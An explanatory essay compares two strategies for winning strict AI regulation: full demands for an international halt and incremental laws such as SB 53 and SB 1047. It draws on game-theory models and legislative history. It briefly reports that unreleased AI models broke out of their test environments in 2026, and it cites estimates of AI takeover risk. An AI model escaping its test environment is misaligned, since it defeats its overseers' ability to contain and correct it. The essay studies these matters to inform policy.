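# Full demands or incremental steps: which strategy is likelier to win strict AI regulation

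## What a full demand and an incremental strategy are

People who want strict legal limits on advanced AI disagree about what to ask governments for. Some publicly ask for the whole policy they think necessary, usually an international stop to the development of more powerful systems. Others campaign for smaller laws that a legislature might pass this year, and expect to campaign for stricter ones later. The two groups often hold similar views of the danger.

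Two documents from 2024 show the contrast. In May the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, published its 2024 communications strategy. It wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In October Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, asked for much less in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Under their proposal, AI companies would tell the public when a model reached a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and protect whistleblowers. They would also publish "safety cases", their written reasons for thinking that a model will not cause a catastrophe, but would not need a regulator to approve them.

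People who ask for modest regulation may still think the risk from AI is high. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Kokotajlo was calling for a delay of years in the arrival of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all domains). MIRI, which represents one side of the debate, says many people at groups with milder public positions privately agree with it, but it names none of them. Individual cases are easy to find, though. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* supports a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but still welcomes light-touch safety laws when they pass. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited AI scientist, has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* includes him among the experts asking for more transparency.

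### Definitions

A full demand is a public request for the whole policy its advocates think is sufficient, and they do not mean it as an opening bid. In an incremental strategy, advocates seek partial measures that can pass now and intend to follow them with stricter ones.

Both definitions depend on what the campaigner believes, so nobody can tell the strategy behind a bill from its text alone. A campaigner who thinks published safety plans are all the regulation AI needs is making a full demand by asking for them, while one who thinks only a worldwide stop would be enough, but asks for the same plans because they can pass, is following an incremental strategy.

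We can score strictness from 0 to 1, where 0 is no rule at all and 1 is an enforced international halt, meaning an open-ended stop to developing more advanced AI. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Position | Level the campaigner thinks sufficient | Level the campaigner asks for now | Level at which the campaigner stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demand for a halt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High opening bid | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
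| Incremental strategy | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Settling for a weak law | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full demand for a mild law | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A legislator sees only the request, so the campaigner who will accept nothing below 1 looks just like the one who is bluffing, until somebody offers 0.5. The campaigners in the last three rows look alike until the law at 0.2 passes, when one keeps campaigning and the other two stop. Much of the mistrust between the groups arises because each has to guess at intentions that the other cannot easily prove.

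### What people confuse with them

MIRI explicitly denies that its call for a halt is an opening bid. *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024), an essay by a member of its communications staff, lists "haggling tactics" among the things MIRI does not use: "We call for what we think is needed — no more, no less." According to the essay, when MIRI says that a halt might have to last decades, it is not secretly hoping for a package of compromise regulations. The essay's author concedes that readers are unused to writers who follow such rules and may look for hidden motives. Whether a demand is full therefore depends on what the speaker intends, though an audience used to ordinary politics can still hear it as a bid.

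A full demand is also different from a radical tactic. A demand concerns what the law should contain, while a blockade or a march is a way of pressing for it. A crowd could block a company's doors to demand only whistleblower protection. MIRI, whose demand is about as strict as any, said in 2024 that it was not investing in protests or grass-roots advocacy because they did not suit its strengths, though some of its staff took part as individuals. It preferred op-eds, podcasts, interviews and a book. Others combine strict demands with protest. Holly Elmore, who argued in 2023 that advocates of a pause should take their case to the public, was by then leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office, according to *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the Astral Codex Ten blog.

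MIRI treats candour about extinction and the demand for a halt as parts of one approach, but people can be candid without demanding a halt. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They went on building larger models. Incrementalists can be just as frank. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* opens with the prospect of AI killing everyone, then goes through the uses of incident reports and whistleblower rules. It acknowledges that someone who asks for a global halt one day and a disclosure law the next may confuse some listeners, but predicts that most people will follow the reasoning. MIRI objects that staff at pragmatic organisations give the public a "watered-down version of the message".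 This is a complaint about candour, and an incrementalist could meet it by stating the whole fear and then explaining why the request is small.

An incremental strategy can also be confused with settling for a weak law. The difference shows after a law passes, when an incrementalist must be able to call it insufficient even if other incrementalists have just celebrated it. In the autumn of 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Within weeks, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was arguing that the law would not be enough for the whole country. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes an earlier California expert report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient".

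Some arguments for partial laws leave open what should come next. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) defended New York's RAISE Act, a bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and take appropriate safeguards against disasters. He argued that if such a bill failed, the likely result was a worse law or none, and that Congress was not about to supply a better one. Incrementalists can make the same argument, but Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general and gives no sign of wanting a halt afterwards. The AI company Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* comes closer to an incremental strategy. It describes disclosure rules as a "practical first step" that could help policymakers find out whether further regulation is warranted. This leaves room for stricter law but does not aim for it, so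 it falls just outside the definition.

### How the dispute arose

The public argument began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter also listed partial measures: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained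 that research in general could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the letter's six-month pause was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lower the cap as training methods improved, and track every specialised chip sold. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky argued that six months would not be enough because the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take half that long.

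Compared with this article, the pause letter does not look like a full demand. A pause has a stated length or end condition, and few people who feared extinction thought six months was enough. When long-termists and forecasters debated pausing online later in 2023, the organisers could not find a participant to defend the six-month version. *Pause For Thought* called the letter a "watered-down compromise" between several positions, signed by people who each supported one of them. The debaters preferred a pause timed for the last moment before dangerous AI, a pause until a regulator was in place, a total stop, or no pause at all. They were a small and unusual group, so their views are weak evidence of what the other thirty thousand signatories thought. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's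 pace.

MIRI had spent most of its existence on technical research but changed course in the same year. Its *Mission and Strategy Update*, from January 2024, gave two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that researchers would learn to control smarter-than-human systems in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. Its new top priority was an international agreement to halt progress toward such systems. Its communications strategy followed in May and stated the full demand outright, because MIRI expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken anything less into an ineffective compromise.

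The incremental strategy took its present shape after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to write safety plans and act reasonably to prevent large-scale disasters. Ball and Kokotajlo publicly disagreed about it but agreed on transparency, which they thought had fewer downsides and a better chance of wide support. According to the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the follow-up bill, SB 53, and a large coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported it.

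On 22 October 2025, weeks after the governor signed SB 53, FLI released a statement much stricter than its 2023 letter. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. FLI counted almost 65,000 names by the end of the month, and the total later passed 134,000.

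Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used the occasion to describe a split in the AI safety community. He said Camp A regards superintelligence as inevitable and wants its own company or country to reach it first, and safely, while Camp B thinks nobody should race for it. He said Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines. Tegmark had invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign the new statement, and none did, although several had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction. Critics answered that people can work for global coordination and still prepare for its failure. The larger problem for this section is that Tegmark divides people by whether they would race, not by whether they favour a full demand or incremental steps. His Camp B includes both a MIRI employee and a supporter of SB 53 who hopes for a ban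 later.

### Who holds which position now

MIRI is the clearest case of a full demand, and campaign groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI also ask for a stop. Encode and ARI work on partial laws. FLI does both. Its newsletter issue *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* asked readers to sign the statement and, a few paragraphs later, praised SB 53 as a landmark that other states should follow.

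Kokotajlo has moved furthest. The plan he and his co-authors published in 2026 would begin with an agreement between the United States and China and spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that they give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of adoption, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. That risk makes it hard to call the plan "sufficient". The plan resembles a full demand in scale, but Kokotajlo defends it as better than the alternatives.

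LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development after unreleased models broke out of their test environments in 2026. In September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown. Ten days later, McQue's guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), described a range of competing factions where many people see two sides.

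### Two hard cases

Journalists and campaigners both read the October 2025 statement as a call for a ban. "Ban" appears in the headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and in the title of FLI's own newsletter, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* uses "moratorium". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says in FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction.

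Russell has a point that the demand differs in form from an outright ban. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market until trials show it to be safe has not banned it in the way that a state bans a nerve agent. But this comparison fits only one of the demand's two conditions, the one about safety. The other is public buy-in, and a developer with a perfect safety case would still have to wait for it. Until both conditions are met, nobody may build superintelligence, whether or not the demand is called a ban.

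The statement is best read as a full demand about the outcome, with the policy still to be written. It is public and does not invite a lower offer, but it leaves out who would enforce the prohibition and where superintelligence begins. Tegmark has defended the omission by arguing that experts and legislators can settle the wording once the political will exists. The statement is also narrower than MIRI's demand. MIRI wants to stop frontier development altogether, whereas people who signed the statement can consistently welcome more capable AI tools that fall short of superintelligence. The two demands do not differ in how long the ban would last. MIRI also wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems one day, once it understands them drastically better, and neither group has named a date.

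MIRI's "off-switch" raises the opposite doubt. MIRI asks for a worldwide shutdown, but it also makes what it calls "a less dramatic request" that governments and laboratories build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development, in case they later decide to do so. The *Mission and Strategy Update* had already named this as the best objective if the political will for a moratorium was lacking. The request fully meets the definition of an incremental strategy because it is a partial measure, chosen because it is easier to get, with something stricter meant to follow.

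MIRI has added a second, lower request, but its stopping point in the table stays at 1, so the halt is not an opening bid. This is consistent with the essay that renounces haggling, which denies only that the halt is a stepping stone to some other policy, whereas the off-switch is a stepping stone to the halt. MIRI would be haggling if it offered to drop the halt in exchange for the off-switch, and neither of its strategy documents contains such an offer.

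## Whether AI rules short of a halt reduce the danger

Suppose a law takes the world 40% of the way to an enforced halt and no stricter law ever follows. If each measure adds to safety, that law has removed a good part of the danger. But it may have removed almost none if regulation does little good until it reaches a certain strictness. People who fear AI equally can disagree about which is true, and their view largely determines which strategy seems sensible to them.

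### Walls and bridges

*Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two views to building a bridge and building a wall. Each brick makes a wall more useful, whatever state the wall is in, but half a bridge is no use to anyone. The post's author had worked on standards for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models, and counts that as wall-building. The author reasons that aviation has solid safety standards, that a mature AI field will need them too, and that people can work on them without a complete explanation of how they save the world. The post's example of bridge-building is MIRI. Yudkowsky asks people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction, and on this view a measure with no chance of achieving that is unhelpful at best. Wall-builders think bridge-builders neglect useful, unglamorous work,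 which bridge-builders expect to make almost no difference.

Several commenters thought the contrast was too neat. One argued that the two groups disagree less about how likely disaster is than about how much a little more effort would reduce that likelihood, which can change as the work goes on. The commenter gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, where slightly better tools might achieve almost nothing but very good ones would make many further gains easy. Someone who believes this is a bridge-builder now and would become a wall-builder once the very good tools existed. Regulation could work the same way. Inspectors may catch nobody if they cannot enter a data centre, but once they can, each extra inspector helps.

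Another commenter offered the analogy of a velociraptor exhibit whose wall has gaps, so that making the wall higher is useless until someone closes them. The objection is fair to raise against any single scale of strictness, including the 0-to-1 scale used here. A severe law in one country and a mild law in every country might both score 0.4, but developers could avoid only the first by moving to another country.

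A third, playing devil's advocate for the wall, cited climate change. The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty that has helped without solving the problem. It depended on thousands of small jobs, such as designing instruments to measure gases in ice cores. Losing any one of them would hardly have mattered, but without most of them there might have been no treaty.

A further comment traces the disagreement to a technical question, which is how much rules can reduce the chance that superintelligence goes wrong. The risk of catastrophe is the chance that anyone builds superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong under the rules then in force. If a partial law cuts the second chance from 0.6 to 0.3, to use invented figures, it halves the risk. If the law cuts that chance only from 0.98 to 0.96, because nobody knows how to control such a system under any rules, it does very little,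 and the only good option is to stop anyone building one. MIRI holds something close to the second view.

### An example with an unknown threshold

Nobody knows how strict an AI rule has to be to remove the danger. If a rule below some strictness T does nothing and a rule at or above T removes the danger completely, then a rule of strictness s is worth P(T ≤ s), the probability that it is strict enough.

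Suppose an incremental strategy has a 0.7 chance of producing a law of strictness 0.4 and otherwise produces nothing. If T, the minimum strictness needed, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the law has a 0.4 chance of being strict enough, so the strategy's overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A full demand wins either a halt, which is always strict enough, or nothing, so it is the better choice only if its chance of winning a halt is above 0.28.

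A second campaigner might think there is only a 0.05 chance that a law at 0.4 would be enough. The incremental strategy is then worth 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the full demand beats it if its chance of success is above 3.5 per cent. If a halt had the 5 to 20 per cent chance that Kokotajlo and his co-authors give their own slowdown plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the full demand would be the worse strategy for the first campaigner and the better one for the second across that whole range.

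Someone who thinks each step adds the same amount of safety would also value the law at 0.4. So a campaigner who is sure there is a threshold, but has no idea where it lies, should make the same choice as that person. A campaigner would have to be confident that the threshold is high to dismiss partial laws.

The example is unfair to incrementalists in one respect, because they do not intend to stop at 0.4. If there were a one in ten chance that a full halt followed the partial law, the strategy would be worth 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.10, to the second campaigner, and roughly two thirds of that would come from the possible halt. So for anyone who thinks the threshold is high, the case for a partial law depends mostly on momentum, meaning that an earlier partial law makes later rules more likely or stricter.

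The example also favours the full demand, because it assumes that any halt governments agree to will last. If a halt had only an even chance of lasting long enough, the thresholds of 28 and 3.5 per cent would double to 56 and 7 per cent.

### Whether the threshold is close to a full halt

MIRI replies that T is less uncertain than the first campaigner supposes. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that developers have little understanding of how their systems work and no robust way to steer them. Gaining enough understanding to proceed safely could take decades. A rule that lets companies reach superintelligence before then would fail, however many safety plans they had to publish.

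Barnett and Scher compare four futures. In the first, countries build the means to stop AI development and later use them. In the others, the US government races for dominance, private companies carry on under light regulation, or rival states slow one another down by threatening sabotage. They conclude that all but the first carry "an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm". Their ratings are their own judgements. None of the four futures includes strict domestic licensing or a negotiated slowdown, the cases most likely to show whether something short of a halt could work.

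Barnett and Scher's ratings also do not show a sharp threshold. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium where threats of sabotage keep progress slow, and high under light regulation. A medium risk of extinction may well be unacceptable, but it is better than a high one. The threshold seems to depend partly on how much risk they will accept, and a campaigner who wants the lowest risk available should see some value in moving from high to medium.

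Other specialists expect larger gains from measures short of a halt. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation allowed about ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent if almost nobody made an effort. The intermediate cases include one in which the US government secures one to three years for this work and one in which a leading company uses a lead of a few months for it. If Greenblatt is right, most of the reduction in risk does not require an open-ended halt. These are one forecaster's estimates, though, and the plans differ in political will and effort as well as in what the law requires.

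*Plan A* is a useful test because it is very strict but stops short of a halt. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, describes the scheme in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5 per cent of existing ones and audit each other's data centres. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

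In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected responses to the plan. Greenblatt thought it would hold up fairly well under partial or poor implementation, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot on their own and a badly executed version could be improved. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that the plan would work as written, because he expected humans working with AIs on the problem to settle on wrong answers. But he could imagine the attempt producing evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut everything down, so to him it "doesn't look completely fatal". Even someone who puts the threshold near 1 can therefore see some value in a regime below it, as a route to the halt.

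In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, judges restraint by how long it delays AI rather than how strict it is, and weighs each year of delay against what people lose by waiting. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. By this reasoning, a slowdown that collapses after three years still does good if researchers can use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they can. They would rather use it to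 enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on the problem, but Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade.

Carlsmith also doubts that a halt could last for decades. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they would struggle to detect a secret team improving algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably also slow algorithmic research, which would lengthen those times. Alexander adds that arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026,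 and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

These doubts weaken the case for a halt but don't show that weaker rules are enough. If safety really needs decades and no agreement can last that long, both strategies fail. Carlsmith accepts that people have reason to concentrate on winning a ban of several decades if they are highly confident that nothing else could save humanity. He objects to that confidence, mainly in defence of technical safety research, which some advocates of a ban would abandon.

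Some partial measures are worth having even if they don't make anyone safer immediately. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI because chips spread, algorithms improve, or a company releases a catastrophically dangerous model that nobody can recall. He recommends steps that impose little burden now and keep a later halt possible. In the example, such a step might score only 0.1 for strictness but still be valuable, because without it the chance of reaching a score of 1 could fall to zero. This favours laws that track chips or prepare inspections over laws of similar strictness that do neither.

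### Whether a weak rule can do harm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a game-theory model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show how a weak rule could make a product less safe than it would be with no rule.

The players are a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use such as medical screening. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both. The two firms then agree how to divide the revenue. Next the developer brings the model to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise before selling the product. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

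In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters and buyers pay more for a safer product. Let the developer bring safety to b₀ and the specialist bring it to a final level of b₁. With the simplest costs and an even split of the revenue, the payoffs are:

- developer: b₁/2 − b₀²
- specialist: b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)²

Without a rule, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Each firm stops at 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

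Now the regulator imposes a floor of 0.4 on the specialist alone. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded the floor. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 in order to sell. The developer then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than before. The specialist has to do all the work and keeps only 0.04, but that is still more than it would get by refusing the deal. Without the floor, spending nothing would reduce the developer's earnings to 0.125, because a specialist who received a model with no safety built in would add only 0.25.

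The same formulas give the results of other rules, with the revenue still divided evenly:

| Rule | Developer brings safety to | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.6 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

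In this case, only floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Lower ones change nothing, and a somewhat higher one raises safety even though the developer still shifts most of the work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level backfires in every game of this simple form in which the two firms share the revenue. The drop can be tiny. In the example they use for their first proof, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

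The last row of the table shows their more hopeful result, in which floors on both firms double the product's safety and leave both firms richer. A private promise between the firms could not achieve this, because once the developer had paid for its share, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had agreed. The law makes the promise binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

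In the illustrated case, one developer and three specialists choose both performance and safety. A safety floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and reduces the total across all three. A floor on the developer alone raises safety slightly in every field. Floors of 0.8 on the developer and 1.2 on the specialists keep that gain and raise safety further in the least safe field.

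The harm therefore depends on whom the rule targets. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on the largest developers, so a floor that applies only to specialists doesn't represent either law well. The result is a better argument against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the underlying models.

The model also has limited bearing on extinction risk, because it contains no catastrophe and no rival countries, and its regulator cannot order a halt. It assumes that customers will pay for safety. A customer will pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but most of the people a runaway AI would kill are not the developer's customers. If buyers in the simple game paid nothing for safety, neither firm would provide any without a rule, and no floor could make matters worse.

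Restraint can do harm in other ways, several of which apply more to strict rules than to weak ones. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing an international slowdown would concentrate power, for example if one country used military supremacy to police everyone else or if all advanced development moved into a single project. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. He is less worried about domestic regulation, because a regulator doesn't have to build AI itself, just as an aviation agency can approve aircraft without building any. But a country that regulates alone could still lose ground to rivals abroad.

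### What the chance of a halt depends on

The value of a full demand depends on its chance of success, which many critics put near zero because they think no great power would stop while its rival might continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that belief with a model of two states that want superintelligence. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition.

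Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races against a pausing rival is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which is ruinous for both. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Catastrophe is worth −C, so C = 2 means the state regards catastrophe as twice as bad as a safe win is good.

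If two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The paper's formulas then imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6 and pause if it is above about 8.9, whatever the other does. Between those values, each prefers to match its rival, so a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

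These figures depend on the assumptions. With more uncertainty about the technology, the turning points fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. They also fall if the loser keeps some of the benefits. A government that put the danger of racing at 5 per cent instead of 15 would join a pausing rival only if C were at least 2.9. A state that is well ahead may be willing to pause while the state behind races to overtake it.

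Carlsmith makes a similar point with simpler numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is a lot to risk for the chance to lead the world. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each hunter will help to catch the stag if the others do, and otherwise goes after a hare alone. A country that says its rival is bound to cheat may bring about the race it predicted. Carlsmith adds that this reasoning fails if one player does not believe in the danger, since that player will rush regardless.

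The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is more attractive than a real halt would be, because it carries no risk and still ends with one of the two states winning superintelligence safely. MIRI's halt might last for decades with no winner. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that knows the true value of C, and it leaves out inspectors, elections and any second round. It can't show whether partial rules would do better than a halt, because its states can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, more safety work while development continues, and guess that it would be rational only in a narrow range of conditions.

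They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite the 2023 open letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and new government institutes that test AI models. This is good evidence that officials take the danger more seriously than they used to. But it does not show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A government can open a testing institute without giving up anything it hopes to gain from the race.

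If the model is roughly right, persuasion also has to pass a threshold before it changes what governments do. Moving two evenly matched governments from C = 0.5 to C = 1.5 would not affect either one's actions, but a small further shift would make a mutual pause possible. From there until C reaches 8.9, each government mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. Governments could verify this with chip tracking and inspections, and a legislature can start to build both before anyone has agreed to a halt.

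## How a demand is weakened before it becomes law

A bill to track chips or send inspectors into data centres may lose its most useful parts before it becomes law. This loss of binding provisions during negotiation is called erosion.

MIRI made its full demand in 2024 partly because it expected erosion. Its argument rests on four claims:

1. Legislators pass laws by compromise, giving up a little here to gain a little there.
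2. Compromise removes the provisions that bind.
3. What remains is too weak to prevent a catastrophe.
4. Legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

MIRI concludes that advocates should explain the whole danger to policymakers and ask for the whole remedy. Its prediction covers "most legislation", so a single bill that survived intact would not disprove it. Three American bills on the most advanced AI, two from California and one from New York, are a better test because their successive versions show what each one lost.

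### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), mainly concerned models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, roughly the generation after GPT-4. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. If so, it had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If not, it had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and follow guidance from a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The state's attorney general could sue over any violation and seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or up to 30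 per cent for a later violation.

The February text also barred developers from starting to train a model while there was an unreasonable risk that somebody, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a disaster. If nobody knows how to make such models safe, as some people think, this clause comes close to a ban on training them, although developers would have made the first judgement of the risk themselves. The clause was no longer in the bill when it reached the governor.

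Some early changes strengthened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to "clarify and strengthen" it, including one that removed an exemption from some duties. The February text called for third-party audits only "as appropriate", but the version that passed required them every year from 2026.

The largest cuts followed a 23 July letter from Anthropic (2024), which objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for officials to know what worked. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It wanted companies to write their own plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also asked the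 legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division and remove the word "perjury". Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made every change it requested, and said it might or might not support the bill if only some were made.

Wiener granted most of the list on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes. The attorney general could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. An existing state agency would take over the main tasks of the Frontier Model Division. Developers would file an ordinary statement of compliance, and would owe "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a disaster. Some amendments were stricter than the old text. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols,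 and auditors would have to follow binding rules and could be fined for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, complained that the state could now do almost nothing until something terrible had happened. This overstates it a little, since the state could still act on an imminent threat, but his objection to relying on liability is a good one. Lawsuits take years, and a company may prefer to take the risk and deal with the courts afterwards. Liability also deters least where the danger is greatest, because no company can pay for damage beyond its own worth, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

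The concessions won little support. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve" society's ability to prevent serious risks, but still objected to the auditing rules and to the powers of the agency that had replaced the division. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill, but wrote that "substantial problems" remained with its underlying design. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), and eight of California's members of Congress asked the governor to veto it. Anthropic had predicted that the bill would attract broader support once the legislature removed provisions outside its "safety core", but much of the opposition remained after most of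 those provisions were gone.

Both houses nevertheless passed the bill in late August, by about three to one. The version they sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still required developers to hire independent auditors and to be able to shut their models down. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

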